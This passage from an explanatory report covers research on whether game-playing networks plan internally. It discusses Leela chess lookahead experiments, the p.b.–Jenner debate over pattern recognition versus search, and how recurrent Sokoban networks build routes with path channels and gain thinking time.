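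This produced a separate chess player for the input and for each of the 15 layers, numbered from 0. The players competed in a tournament that gave each an Elo rating. On the Elo scale, a 400-point advantage corresponds to an expected score of about 91%.

| Move choice read after | Input | Layer 0 | Layer 5 | Layer 10 | Layer 11 | Layer 12 | Layer 13 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
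| Elo rating | 351 | 609 | 993 | 1,082 | 1,117 | 1,356 | 1,670 | 2,268 |

Sandmann and colleagues divide the curve into three phases. Strength rises quickly up to layer 5, then by only 89 points over the next five layers. The rise resumes at around layer 11, and the last three layers add 1,151 points, more than all the earlier layers combined. The researchers also ran the players as bots on Lichess, where their ratings followed much the same curve.

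The network's top move can change from layer to layer, and its ranking of the legal moves has almost nothing in common with the final ranking until about layer 12. In one puzzle, Black wins by sacrificing a knight on g3 and then mating with a rook on h6. The earliest layers mostly favour captures. The knight move leads after layer 6 with 27% probability, but a queen check that loses the queen for nothing overtakes it after layers 9 and 10. After layer 12, rook to h6 leads with 52%. The knight move returns to the top after layer 13 and finishes at 88%.

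Sandmann and colleagues interpret the rook move as a positional one. But it is also the mating move at the end of the winning line, so the logit lens may be decoding a representation of that future move as a choice for the current position. More generally, the output stage was trained on the last layer's activations, so an earlier layer may contain useful information in a form that the output stage can't decode. The ratings in the table would then understate what the network has computed by that layer. One remedy is to train a translator for each layer, but the usual translators learn to reproduce the final output. Sandmann and colleagues avoided them because they wanted to find cases where a middle layer and the output disagree.

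The sharp rise begins at layer 12, which contains L12H12. Lookahead may contribute to the rise, but the layer has 23 other heads, and the ratings come from whole games rather than positions chosen because they need lookahead. *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (2026) reports that a chess network with fixed weights relies on deeper attention layers at higher skill levels, and likens this to human players, who plan more moves ahead as their expertise grows. However, using deeper layers does not necessarily mean looking at longer lines, because layers are stages of processing, not moves.

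The plateau and the late rise occur within a single decision, so they are not evidence that the ability emerged abruptly in training.

### Puzzles that the output gets wrong

In some puzzles, the correct move ranks first at a middle layer but not at the output. Sandmann and colleagues call these "forgotten puzzles". They collected 8,648 of them, using much the same difficulty filter as Jenner and colleagues and also requiring that Leela could play the rest of the winning line once given the first move. The same filter produced 23,601 puzzles that Leela solved, so forgotten puzzles are not rare. They also found forgotten puzzles in the four other Leela networks they examined.

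In one example, Black can capture on f1 with the queen and mate on the following move. Every alternative loses. The capture's probability changes as follows:

| Read after | Layer 0 | Layer 6 | Layer 11 | Layer 12 | Layer 13 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the winning capture | 46% | 48% | 60% | 88% | 31% | 6% |

At the output, Leela's favourite is a queen move to c8, with 37%.

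Sandmann and colleagues repeated Jenner and colleagues' three experiments on the forgotten puzzles and concluded that lookahead had worked as usual but something later had overridden it. They were testing whether lookahead had instead failed, with the middle layers finding the right move by luck or by a crude preference for captures. The third move's landing square was again unusually important in the middle and late layers. The link in L12H12 also mattered again, and in 62% of forgotten puzzles, removing it had a larger effect than removing the head's other 4,095 weights. A probe identified the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% for solved puzzles.

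The point at which the solution disappeared supports this. Each layer first uses attention to exchange information between squares, then processes each square separately in a feed-forward step. In 63% of the forgotten puzzles, the correct move still ranked first after the last layer's attention step and lost first place only in the final feed-forward step.

Still, a correct move at a middle layer doesn't always come from lookahead. In the queen puzzle, the winning capture already has 46% after layer 0, where captures do well in general. Sandmann and colleagues ran a stricter test on 2,068 puzzles in which patching had detected lookahead and the correct move led after layer 13. Removing the link in L12H12 displaced the correct move in 30% of them, compared with 6% when they removed the strongest other link in the head. Also removing the matching link in a second head raised the figure to 44%.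 These are minimum estimates, because the information can take other routes. They show that many of the middle-layer solutions depended on lookahead, but not that most did.

Leela's second output, which estimates the chances of a win, draw and loss, complicates the claim that the network had "solved" these puzzles. It gave the forgotten positions an average winning chance of only 22%, against 63% for the solved ones. After the researchers played the correct move, the estimate rose to 76%. So the network rated the forgotten positions as winning once the first move had been played, but not before.

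### What overrode the solutions

In the 8,648 positions where Leela missed the correct move, 87% of the winning lines involve a sacrifice, and more than three-quarters of the correct first moves are checks. Leela chose a quiet move instead in 68% of cases. Sandmann and colleagues suspected that training had given the late layers a preference for safe play, which is sensible in most games but wrong in these positions.

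To measure this preference, they took definitions of concepts such as king safety and threats from an older version of the chess engine Stockfish. For each layer, they calculated how much its preferred moves would change the score for each concept on average. The early and middle layers favoured moves that threatened the opponent, while the later layers gave more weight to protecting the player's own king and reducing the opponent's threats.

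They then steered the network the other way by pushing the activations after layer 13 against the direction that would most increase Leela's tendency to reduce the opponent's threats. They had found this direction using ordinary positions rather than puzzles. With this change, Leela solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. Pushing in random directions helped far less.

The steering shows that a preference for safety influences Leela's output, but not that steering undoes the override specifically. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the steered Leela solved 519 that it had previously missed and missed 129 that it had solved. It solved 62% of the forgotten puzzles in that set, but also 34% of those in which the correct move had never led at any layer. Steering seems to make Leela more aggressive in general, which helps in puzzles because their solutions are so often sacrifices.

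The training target does not seem to explain the forgotten puzzles. Training pushes Leela's move probabilities towards the results of a search program. When Sandmann and colleagues ran that program on these puzzles, an average of 93% of its visits went to the correct move. Training on these positions would therefore have pushed the network towards the solution. The last layer adds about 600 Elo points overall, but it seems to have learned preferences that lead to worse moves in unusual positions.

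### Degrees of lookahead within one network

These experiments show that a single number can't describe how far a network looks ahead, because it can use information about a distant move in one position and miss a short mate in another. In favourable exchanges, Leela's lookahead extends to the fifth move and faintly to the seventh. Yet about half of the forgotten puzzles that end in checkmate need only three moves, counting both sides.

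The newer, stronger Leela network also has gaps. Lin and colleagues describe a position in which it assigns 29% to a move that gives immediate checkmate and 36% to a pawn capture. They traced the error to features that exaggerate the importance of defending a pawn on g2. They offer this as a possible explanation for this one blind spot, not for the network's mistakes in general.

Reliability also depends on how familiar the position is. Cruz built simple puzzles in which two first moves each led to mate on the next turn, a situation that never occurred in the Lichess collection. Leela sometimes played neither move. Its success on ordinary puzzles is therefore limited evidence that its ability generalizes, even when the line is short.

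In the forgotten puzzles, the network can look ahead and still choose the wrong move. Sandmann and colleagues' patching test detected lookahead in 86% of the 5,597 forgotten puzzles where it could be applied, and the output was wrong in all of them. Probes alone would find plenty of lookahead in these puzzles, but a researcher who scored only the chosen moves would record none. In the queen puzzle, removing the link in L12H12 cuts the winning capture's final probability from 5.8% to 1.0%, so lookahead still affects the output without deciding it.

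This variation fits the spectrum view more easily than a simple division into planners and non-planners. But it doesn't rule out a shared mechanism that works better in some positions than in others, and L12H12's similar role at several distances is some evidence of one. The variation also doesn't show whether the link from h4 to g6 strengthened throughout training or formed within a short stretch of it, since the finished network could look the same in both cases.

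## The dispute over whether chess lookahead is more than pattern recognition

In 2024, a chess player who writes on the forum LessWrong as p.b. questioned whether Leela looks ahead. The player accepted that patching and probing had found information about future moves inside the network, but thought it might only recognise familiar tactical patterns that take several moves to carry out. Erik Jenner replied, and the two resumed the argument that September, when p.b. published an experiment.

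### The bishop on d2

p.b. described how a network could learn the knight sacrifice on g6 without working anything out. It first learns that the move is often good when Black's king is on h8, a white piece covers g8, and a rook or queen is ready to reach the h-file. At this stage it sometimes sacrifices the knight for nothing. Further training adds exceptions. A black knight on g2 spoils the trick because it guards h4, where the rook has to land. A black bishop on d2 spoils it too, because it can drop back to h6 after the rook's check and block the file. With enough exceptions, the network becomes very good at this type of position, but what it has learned applies to nothing else.

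Such a network still has to represent whether the rook can use h4, so patching h4 would disrupt it, and a probe might well find the rook move in its activations. Because any network that reliably solves the puzzle needs this information, p.b. concluded that Jenner and colleagues' methods could not, even in principle, distinguish stored patterns from a general procedure.

Pattern recognition and lookahead should produce different moves in unfamiliar positions. Suppose no training position contained a piece that could block the mate on h4. A pattern-recognising network may have a general component that computes which squares a bishop can reach, and so may represent that the bishop on d2 can get to h6. But training has not connected this to the knight sacrifice, so the network plays it anyway. A network that looks ahead would follow the line as far as the rook's check, find the bishop's reply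 and reject the sacrifice. It could do this by combining two skills that are easier to learn, predicting moves and assessing the resulting positions.

p.b. is using "lookahead" more strictly than Jenner and colleagues did. In their looser sense, checking h4 as part of a pattern qualifies. Part of the dispute is therefore about words. The rest is about how well Leela's ability carries over to positions unlike those in its training, which experiments on familiar puzzles can't settle.

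### Jenner's spectrum

Jenner did not see a clear boundary between the two. A network that has met one case of a bishop blocking a rook's mate on h4 might apply the lesson:

- only to mates on h4
- to rook mates anywhere on the h-file
- to rook mates on any file
- to mates by a bishop as well
- to a rook that traps the queen instead of the king

The network's recognition of the sacrifice can become more general in the same way. It might recognise the sacrifice on a mirrored board, with the king on a8. It might also learn that the h7 pawn is effectively pinned and so can't protect g6 against any white piece, not just a knight. At the far end of the spectrum is a pure search with no rules of thumb, whose success depends only on the depth of the line and the number of options at each move. Jenner called this an idealised limit that humans don't reach either, and guessed that Leela was somewhere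 in the middle. The main evidence for this guess was that attention heads such as L12H12 do similar work across a wide range of positions.

Later work on a newer Leela network also suggests a mixture. Lin and colleagues found internal features for how each piece moves, which are very general. They also found a feature, already present at layer 3, for checks that force the loss of a rook or queen. About 72% of its activations were in such cases, but it was active in only 12% of all such cases. They attribute such gaps to the network splitting one idea across several narrower features. A collection of narrow detectors for a two-move tactic is close to what p.b. had in mind.

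We also can't assume that a network will generalize even to rotated or reflected boards. In *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?*, Nagar and Tan (2026) trained small language models to play tic-tac-toe and compared their moves on such boards. The models chose matching moves only about 57% of the time, whether or not training had included those boards. Tic-tac-toe positions often have several equally good moves, so a mismatch isn't always a mistake, and these models are very different from Leela. Still, they performed about as well on unfamiliar boards as on familiar ones without consistently treating mirrored boards alike.

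p.b. replied that every step on Jenner's list was still pattern recognition, because lookahead does not depend on how broad a motif is. It means going through the moves to find out what happens, which works even for a mate that nobody has seen before. Deep combinations are almost always new, since the number of possible ones explodes with length, so stored patterns would rarely be enough to find them. p.b. compared this with human play. A strong player makes the knight sacrifice at a glance in a fast game after checking a few conditions, whereas calculating is slow, deliberate work.

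p.b. added that the objection holds without a sharp boundary, as long as some part of the spectrum is plainly pattern recognition and would still have produced Jenner and colleagues' results. This seems right for h4 and the probe. The attention heads are harder to explain this way, since a separate pattern for every position would not need a common route for information about future moves. But a large stock of patterns could share such a route, so the heads don't show what the network would do about a blocking bishop it had never encountered.

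### Composed problems and the winning estimate

p.b. (2024), in *Evidence against Learned Search in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, used Leela's estimate of its winning chances to look for signs of calculation. If the network chooses the first move of a mating line because it has worked out the mate, its estimate should also say that it is winning. If it has only recognised a promising move, the estimate may stay low.

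The test positions came from the website of Schwalbe, the German association for chess composition. Composers design these problems to be hard to guess, and the positions don't look like those in ordinary games. p.b. collected 193,704 problems and checked the solutions with Stockfish, which left 54,424 that were valid under normal rules. In many of them White wins whatever happens and the challenge is to win quickly, which Leela was never trained to do. p.b. therefore kept only the 1,895 with a single winning move, of which 1,274 were mates in fewer than ten moves.

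Leela found the first move in slightly more than half. Three results looked unlike calculation:

- Leela solved deeper mates more often than shallow ones, although each extra move gives a calculating player another chance to go wrong.
- Its estimated chance of winning was around 40% on the mates it solved and 30% on those it missed, and on the solved ones it hardly varied with depth.
- In solved problems where White was far behind in material, the estimate fell to about zero, even though White had a forced win.

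p.b. conceded that a mixture could produce all this, with patterns doing most of the work and lookahead occasionally contributing. But the post did rule out that deliberate calculation accounts for a substantial part of Leela's strength.

The result on depth is the weakest of the three. As p.b. noted, short problems probably have more surprising first moves, because the composer has fewer later moves in which to put a surprise. A network can also find the first move of an eight-move mate without working out the other seven.

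Jenner's main criticism was that the problems were too hard. Leela probably got many first moves right by luck, because the move looked natural, and its winning estimate should not be expected to rise in those cases. Jenner and colleagues had used a weaker network to filter out such cases. Jenner predicted that on p.b.'s problems, the weaker network would give the correct first moves a fair amount of probability, while Leela would be less confident than on the filtered puzzles and would often go wrong later in the line. Jenner also predicted that the patching and ablation effects would be smaller.

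p.b. had considered filtering with a weaker network but expected critics to say that the test then favoured positions that such networks find hard. The discussion ended without either of them testing the predictions. Jenner did agree that lookahead might account for only a small part of Leela's strength, since the original experiments covered a narrow set of puzzles, but thought that p.b.'s problems were too unusual to rule out more.

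Later measurements on filtered puzzles support part of Jenner's criticism. In Sandmann and colleagues' results, the average winning estimates for solved and "forgotten" puzzles differ by about 41 percentage points, compared with about 10 in p.b.'s test. The comparison is rough because the filter selects solved puzzles on which Leela is confident, and forgotten puzzles are only one kind of failure.

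Sandmann and colleagues also explain what the estimate measures. In theory, a position's value should equal the average value of the positions that follow, weighted by how likely the player is to choose each move:

V = Σ p(m) × V(m)

Here p(m) is the probability of move m and V(m) is the chance of winning after it. Leela's estimates roughly follow this rule. The direct estimate was 21.6% and the weighted average was 23.0% on the forgotten puzzles, compared with 63.0% and 70.4% on the solved ones.

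Suppose Leela gives the winning move a probability of 50%, rates its chances after that move at 80%, and rates them at 5% after anything else. Its estimate for the original position should be about 0.5 × 80% + 0.5 × 5% = 42.5%. So an estimate of 40% on a solved problem may mean only that Leela was unsure which move to play, and doesn't show that it failed to see why the right move wins. The estimates near zero are harder to explain this way. If the correct move ranked first with a reasonable probability, V(m), Leela's estimate after that move, must also have been low, which suggests that Leela did not recognise the win even after the first move. p.b. and Jenner could both accept that, p.b. as a sign of pattern recognition and Jenner as a sign of luck.

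A high estimate would not have proved lookahead either, because a network can learn a pattern's usual result along with its first move.

### Whether there is a turning point

When the discussion of the post returned to the spectrum between pattern recognition and search, p.b. now argued that it must have a turning point. A pattern recogniser improves by storing more knowledge, whereas a search procedure needs little, so a network moving towards search should at some point start to discard what it has stored, as small networks do in grokking. p.b. doubted that this had happened in Leela.

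Jenner also suspected that most of Leela's parameters store knowledge and patterns, but saw no turning point. Jenner's spectrum ran from a table listing the right move for every position to a brute-force search, and a network needs less storage as soon as it moves away from the table. Jenner meant the spectrum as a range of possible algorithms, not as a path that training would follow. p.b.'s view therefore predicts, unlike Jenner's, that a chess network that acquired a general search would go through a period of losing stored patterns during training. Experiments on a finished network can't show whether that happened.

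p.b. also suggested retraining Leela on helpmates, problems in which both sides cooperate to get one king mated. A general lookahead procedure should adapt quickly, while most stored patterns would be useless. Jenner expected Leela to learn helpmates faster than an untrained network would, but mostly for reasons closer to pattern recognition, and p.b. accepted that the result would be hard to interpret.

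### Removing a motif from the training data

During the first exchange, p.b. had proposed a more direct test. It would train a network to choose the best move and to predict whether the position contains a forced mate. Positions with one tactical motif would be left out of the mate-prediction data but kept in the move-prediction data, so the network would still learn to play the mating moves. The test would then check whether the network also predicts forced mate in positions with that motif.

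A network that relies on patterns should fail, because its training data never paired this motif with the answer "mate", whereas a network that looks ahead can use its own move predictions to follow the line, assess the final position and recognise the mate. p.b. expected a result between 0% and 100%, predicted a very low score, and would take such a score to mean that the network had not really learned lookahead.

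Jenner also expected a graded result, but thought it would depend on which motif the experimenters removed. The network would probably still predict the mate if they removed a very narrow motif, but Jenner was much less sure about one as broad as all back-rank mates, where a rook or queen mates a king trapped behind its own pawns. The result would also depend on how much computation the two predictors share. Two simple outputs on top of one large network would be more likely to pass than two mostly separate networks.

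Breadth matters because p.b. holds that lookahead doesn't depend on it. If that is right, a network that looks ahead should do about equally well whatever the experimenters remove, which can be tested. The table gives invented results for two networks.

| Mates removed from the mate-prediction data | Network A still recognises | Network B still recognises |
|---|---|---|
| Rook mates on h4 after a knight sacrifice | 94% | 92% |
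| All rook mates on the h-file | 92% | 65% |
| All rook mates on any file | 91% | 24% |
| All mates by a rook or queen | 89% | 6% |

An experiment that removed only the first motif would have found no real difference between Networks A and B. Network A behaves as p.b. says lookahead should. Network B generalises to cases closely related to its training examples. Most of Jenner's spectrum consists of networks like B, though the drop comes earlier in some than in others.

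Even a clear score can have more than one explanation. A predictor that answers "mate" in every sharp-looking position would get 100%, so the test also needs near-identical positions in which the mate fails, such as one with a black bishop on d2. The predictor could also score well without following the line. While learning to choose moves, the network may develop a feature for "this sacrifice works", and the mate predictor may have learned from other motifs that this feature usually goes with mate. A low score could mean that the network looks ahead when it chooses a move but the mate predictor doesn't use the result.

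### The nearest experiments

Nobody appears to have published results from this test. It requires control over the training data, so researchers would have to train new networks instead of examining the already trained Leela network.

Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025), in *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, come closest to testing whether a network can find winning lines without having seen the patterns involved. They trained a 270-million-parameter transformer to copy Stockfish's moves, after removing about 2.5 million of roughly 528 million positions. The removed positions contained sets of pieces that can arise only when a pawn promotes, such as three white queens or two white bishops on squares of the same colour. The network still solved 54.7% of puzzles with such pieces from start to finish, compared with 58.8% of ordinary ones, so it could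 find winning lines with sets of pieces it had not seen in training. But a third queen is not a tactical motif, the usual mating patterns remained in the training data, and the network had no separate mate prediction to test.

The network's performance fell further as the positions became stranger. On artificial boards with up to 15 white knights, it still made a legal move 90% of the time, but its move was among Stockfish's top ten only 14% of the time. Mészáros and colleagues also entered it in tournaments against five weakened versions of Stockfish. It came third of six in standard chess but fifth in Chess960, which shuffles the pieces' starting positions. On Lichess, where it played humans as well as programs, its ratings in the two variants were almost the same. Mészáros and colleagues suggest the results differ because Stockfish searches equally well from any starting position, while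 human opponents, like the network, lose the help of memorised openings. These results fit the middle of Jenner's spectrum better than either end.

Two studies of language models report worse failures, but these are weaker evidence about lookahead. Tang (2026), in *Generalization or Memorization?*, trained small models on chess positions paired with the best move. A model trained on 13 million puzzle positions found the best move in 82% of positions from mating puzzles, while one trained only on positions from Stockfish's games found it in 2%. Tang argues that pattern-matching explains most of the success of chess-trained language models. However, the second model saw only about 55,000 positions and usually failed to produce a legal move, so its score doesn't test lookahead. The first model had seen every puzzle theme in training, because Tang held back individual puzzles rather than whole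 themes.

*Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess* (2026) used randomly generated positions with few pawns, on the reasoning that a player without familiar structures has to calculate. The language models played badly and made many more illegal moves. p.b.'s composed problems relied on similar reasoning and have the same limitation, which is that a network can fail in an unfamiliar position for reasons unrelated to lookahead. The removed-motif test avoids this because the network was trained on the moves whose outcome it must predict.

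## Plan-building inside trained Sokoban networks

The chess experiments show that information about future moves affects Leela's choice, but not how the network computes that information. For a network that plays Sokoban, researchers have traced much of the computation to individual weights. The network builds routes by repeating one rule, so its plans get longer with more computing time.

### Why Sokoban rewards planning

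In Sokoban, the player pushes a box one square by walking into it, if the square beyond the box is free. The player can't pull boxes, so a box in a corner stays there, and a box in a narrow corridor may block it permanently. Most levels in this research have four boxes and four targets on a 10 × 10 grid with walls around the edge.

The rewards in training encourage hasty pushes. The agent gets 1 point for putting a box on a target, 10 for finishing the level, and a small penalty for every move. Pushing the nearest box onto the nearest target earns a point at once, but it may cut the agent off from the other boxes.

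### A network that computes several times per move

Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019), in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, trained networks on Sokoban by reward alone, without a model of the game or a search procedure. Their Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC) has a memory laid out like the board, with 32 numbers for every square in each layer. To update a square, the network combines the square's numbers with those of its eight neighbours, using small tables of weights, called kernels, that are the same for every square.

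The network also repeats its computation before each move. If s is the memory, x is the board and f is one pass through the layers, the version that worked best computes

s_new = f(f(f(s, x), x), x)

Each application of f is called a tick. This version has three layers and runs three ticks per move, so nine layers of computation precede each move. The memory carries over to the next move.

Guez and colleagues judged planning by behaviour. They expected a planner to cope with new situations, to learn from little data and to benefit from extra thinking time, and they found all three:

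- **New situations.** After a billion steps of training, the network solved 99% of unseen levels. Three designs with planning structure built in solved between 56% and 84%. The network had trained only with four boxes, but with seven its success rate fell by just 3.5%.
- **Little data.** When the network trained on only 10,000 levels, its success rate was 6.5% lower on new levels than on the training levels. For a smaller version with one layer and one tick, the gap was 33.5%.
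- **Thinking time.** Forcing the player to stand still for up to ten moves at the start raised the success rate on harder levels by about 5%. A recurrent network without the board-shaped memory gained nothing.

The third result suggests planning most strongly. The board doesn't change while the player stands still, so any improvement must come from further computation on the same input. But that computation could also refine rules of thumb that involve no plan, so researchers needed evidence from inside the network to argue that it plans.

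### Reading the plan and changing it

Bush and colleagues trained two probes on a DRC network. For each square, one predicted whether the player would step onto it later, and from which direction. The other predicted whether the player would push a box off it, and which way. Each probe was given only the 32 numbers that one layer stored for that square, yet it did far better than a probe given the raw board. Adding the numbers for neighbouring squares barely helped, so the network seems to store its plan square by square. When the researchers drew the predictions as arrows on the board, the arrows mostly formed connected routes from boxes to targets.

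These plans can cover most of a level. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) found that a similar probe could predict at least 90% of box pushes 50 moves in advance, excluding the first five moves of each level, when the plan is still forming. In *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, Du and Chung (2026) gave AI agents a trained network but not Bush and colleagues' paper. The agents rediscovered 76% of the paper's findings on average. They recovered a higher share of the probing results than of the results on plan formation or interventions.

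To test whether the plan affects behaviour, Bush and colleagues built 400 levels with a short and a long route, 200 where the routes were for the player and 200 where they were for a box. Without intervention, the network takes the short route. They tried to steer it onto the long one by adding vectors from the probes, and counted an attempt as a success only if the network solved the level by the long route. As a baseline, they used vectors of similar size from untrained probes.

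| Vectors added | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player's route, trained probes | 95% | 90% | 99% |
| Player's route, random probes | 34% | 30% | 28% |
| Box's route, trained probes | 56% | 73% | 81% |
| Box's route, random probes | 32% | 31% | 4% |

The random vectors succeeded surprisingly often, and their results varied widely between probes. Evidently, disturbing the short route is sometimes enough to send the player the other way. The clearest result is therefore for boxes in the third layer, where the trained vectors succeeded in 81% of attempts and the random ones in 4%.

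These levels were simple and purpose-built. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues intervened on difficult standard levels and got lower rates. They could redirect a box in a chosen direction 49% of the time. Many of the failures were pushes that would have got the box stuck. When they tried all three alternative directions and counted a success if any worked, the rate rose to 82.5%. For the player's own steps, the rate was only 21% by the same measure.

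This doesn't necessarily conflict with the 90% to 99% that Bush and colleagues achieved. In their levels, the player had to walk to a distant group of boxes, so it had a real choice of route. On an ordinary level, the player's steps mostly follow from where the boxes have to go.

### The rule that builds a route

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) found in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* that the plan is visible without a probe. Each of the network's three layers stores 32 numbers for every square, and each number, taken across all squares, forms a map of the board called a channel. Many of the 96 channels have a simple meaning. In a "push right" channel, for example, a high value on a square means the network will push a box right from there.

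The kernels that connect these channels build the routes. Leaving out turns and much of the network's internal machinery, the update for the "push right" channel along one row has roughly this form:

R_new(x) = g( k·R(x) + a·R(x − 1) + b·R(x + 1) − w·D(x) + e(x) )

R(x) and D(x) are the values of "push right" and "push down" at square x, and e(x) is the input from the board. The function g keeps the result within bounds, and k, a, b and w are positive weights.

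A route starts with e(x), which is positive at boxes and next to targets. The term a·R(x − 1) extends it forward, because a box pushed right from x − 1 lands on x, where the next push starts. The term b·R(x + 1) extends it backward from the target, because a box needed at x + 1 can be pushed there from x. Other kernels join channels for different directions so that routes can turn. These kernels are weaker, so a route normally runs straight until something blocks it.

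Near walls and targets, e(x) is negative, which stops the route from extending further. Negative values also spread back towards the box, because if a wall makes R(x + 1) negative, the term b·R(x + 1) lowers R(x), which in turn lowers R(x − 1), and so on. The kernel that extends routes backward from targets therefore also erases routes that lead from a box into a wall. Similarly, the forward kernel erases bad routes that started from a target.

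The term −w·D(x) makes directions compete. If "push down" is stronger than "push right" on a square, it suppresses "push right". This competition applies only in the short-term channels, which hold pushes due within about ten moves. Separate long-term channels hold later pushes without this competition, so the network can plan for one box to cross a square to the right and another to cross it downwards later. Once the first push is over, the second moves into the short-term channels.

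Taufeeque and colleagues read this rule from the weights, then tested it:

- They erased what 59 path-related channels had stored from earlier moves, and the network's success rate fell by 58%. Erasing the other 37 channels lowered it by 11%, and erasing 37 random path-related ones lowered it by 41%.
- They removed the connections between "push down" and "push right" on a level with two equally good routes. Both routes then stayed active, whereas normally one suppresses the other within a couple of moves.
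- They turned negative values positive in cases where a neighbouring part of the plan was about to fade. This stopped the fading in 85% of cases in the long-term channels and 49% in the short-term ones, where negative values have other uses too.

In one 20 × 20 level, the network extended a route backwards from the target. The route went up past a junction, turned and hit a wall. The network then erased the route back to the junction and extended the other branch until it met the line from the box. When the researchers made the values at the wall positive, the network planned a route straight through the wall.

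### One board, tick by tick

An invented board shows the parts of the rule working together. Everything outside the grid is wall.

| | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | floor | player | floor | floor | floor | floor | floor | floor |
| **2** | floor | box | floor | floor | floor | floor | floor | floor |
| **3** | wall | floor | wall | wall | wall | wall | wall | target |

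To win, the player walks round to A2, pushes the box right six times to H2, then goes to H1 and pushes it down. The easiest first move, stepping down from B1, pushes the box into B3, which has walls on three sides, so the player can never get it out.

Suppose that every tick extends each line by one square and that negative values travel at the same speed.

| After tick | "Push right" is active on | "Push down" is active on |
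|---|---|---|
| 1 | B2 | B2, H2 |
| 2 | B2, C2, G2 | B2, B3, H2 |
| 3 | B2, C2, D2, F2, G2 | B2, B3, H2 |
| 4 | B2 to G2 | B2, H2 |
| 5 | B2 to G2 | H2 |

In tick 1, the box activates both directions on its own square. The target activates "push down" on H2, because a push from there would finish the level.

**On tick 2**, the lines from the box grow to C2 and B3. The line from the target can't continue up to H1, because the player could never stand above a box there. It turns instead and activates "push right" on G2.

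**Tick 3.** The lines along row 2 grow towards each other, leaving only E2 empty. The downward line runs into the wall below B3, which produces a negative value.

**Tick 4.** The two lines meet at E2 and complete the route. The negative value spreads up to B3 and erases the push there.

**Tick 5.** The negative value reaches B2 and erases "push down" from the box's square. Only the correct route is left.

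A network with three ticks per move has to act after tick 3, when down and right are both still active on B2. In the network that Taufeeque and colleagues studied, the weights break ties between down and right in favour of down, so the player would step down and lose. If the player stood still for one move, the network would get three more ticks, enough to correct the plan before anything irreversible happened.

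The real network would probably solve this board immediately, because each of its three layers can extend a line in a single tick. On the 20 × 20 board, its plans reached seven to ten squares from the box and the target within the first four moves. But the same problem arises on larger or more complicated boards.

### More ticks, longer plans

Bush and colleagues measured how plans develop by making the player stand still for five moves, which gave the network 15 extra ticks. Averaged over 1,000 levels, the probes' predictions of what the player would eventually do kept improving over those ticks.

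They then tested whether the network used the time to look further ahead. In the test levels, one box and its target are at the far end of a corridor, and another target is at the entrance with a box beside it. Pushing the nearer box onto the entrance target earns a point but seals the corridor. The player has to push that box out of the way instead, but the network's plan provides no reason to do this until it extends back from the far end to the entrance.

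| Corridor length (squares) | 2 | 6 | 10 | 14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idle moves needed to solve at least half the levels | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

With t idle moves, the network could thus handle corridors of about 2 + 4t squares, as expected if each tick extends the plan by a roughly fixed distance. The test covers only four corridor lengths, in levels that share one layout, so the exact rate matters less than the steady increase.

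With a fixed thinking time and no idle moves, the network solves most levels with a two-square corridor and fails most with a 14-square one. It applies the same rule in both, but in the longer corridor it runs out of ticks before it has repeated the rule enough times. A researcher who tested only those two lengths might wrongly conclude that the network plans in one case and not in the other. Its latent planning depth is graded because it depends on the number of repetitions, but the rule itself isn't graded in this way.

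The network also gains time without help from researchers. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues noticed that the player often walks in a loop and returns to where it started without touching a box, although every step costs it points. They recorded 13,702 such loops on medium-difficulty levels, mostly beginning within the first five moves. Several experiments suggest that most of them are not accidents:

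- Six forced idle moves at the start removed about 75% of the early loops.
- When the researchers replaced a loop with idle moves of the same length, the player then followed its original path for at least 30 moves in at least 60% of levels.
- When they trained new networks that could stand still at a lower cost than walking, idle moves largely replaced the loops.

On hard levels, plans were also worse than usual when a loop began, and they grew by 2.0 squares per move during loops, compared with 1.4 at other times. A probe could barely detect from the activations whether the player was in a loop, so there is no sign that the network represents that it is stalling. Training could have produced the looping simply because agents that walked in loops ruined fewer levels.

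Extra time helps mainly by preventing early mistakes. The network solved some levels only when given six idle moves. On these levels, it pushed the first box onto a target about four moves too early when it had no idle moves. But success dropped slightly with more than 16 idle moves.

### Where the rule stops working

Because the kernels are the same at every square, the rule can run on boards of any size. The network's last stage only accepts a 10 × 10 grid, so in 2024 Taufeeque and colleagues replaced it with probes that read the next move from the activations. The modified network solved 64 of 484 levels that were larger than 10 squares in both directions, compared with 221 of 486 that fitted the original grid. The largest levels it solved had three to four times the area of those in training. These figures probably understate how well the rule transfers, because the larger levels are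 often hard for people too and the replacement stage matched the original's output only about 78% of the time.

A simpler test used zig-zag levels, where the player has to take boxes along one winding path with no real choices to make. The network solved these on boards up to 15 × 15 but failed on anything larger, however much time it was given.

According to the 2025 study, this happens because the values in the path channels weaken as a route gets longer, and training on small boards never required them to last. When Taufeeque and colleagues multiplied the weights that update the memory by 1.2, the network solved zig-zag levels up to 25 × 25. Larger factors could make the activity chaotic and leave the network unable to abandon a bad route.

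Depth therefore depends on at least the number of ticks and how well each tick preserves the values. Both can vary continuously. If a network's weights slowly grew stronger during training, its depth could increase smoothly long after the rule itself had formed, so a score based on depth would not show when the rule formed. Bush and colleagues provide more direct evidence by comparing the plan representations themselves with the benefit from thinking time across checkpoints.

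### Other networks and games

Taufeeque and colleagues found similar mechanisms in four more networks of the same design, each trained from different random weights. All four had similar path channels and extension kernels, and most showed the same competition between directions.

The smaller version, with one layer and one tick, also forms plans and improves them with extra time. Its probe was less accurate, especially for distant pushes, with an F1 score (which balances false alarms against misses) of 72%, compared with 86% for the larger network. This suggests that the smaller network plans less far ahead and less reliably, though nobody has traced its weights in the same detail.

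A network can form a plan without repeating its layers. Taufeeque and colleagues also trained a ResNet, which passes each board through a fixed series of layers and keeps no memory between moves. A probe that read all its layers predicted future box pushes with an F1 score of 84.5%. The plan forms over the early and middle layers, and the network computes it afresh on every move, so waiting doesn't improve it. The number of layers limits how much computation can go into the plan. The ResNet also solved fewer difficult levels.

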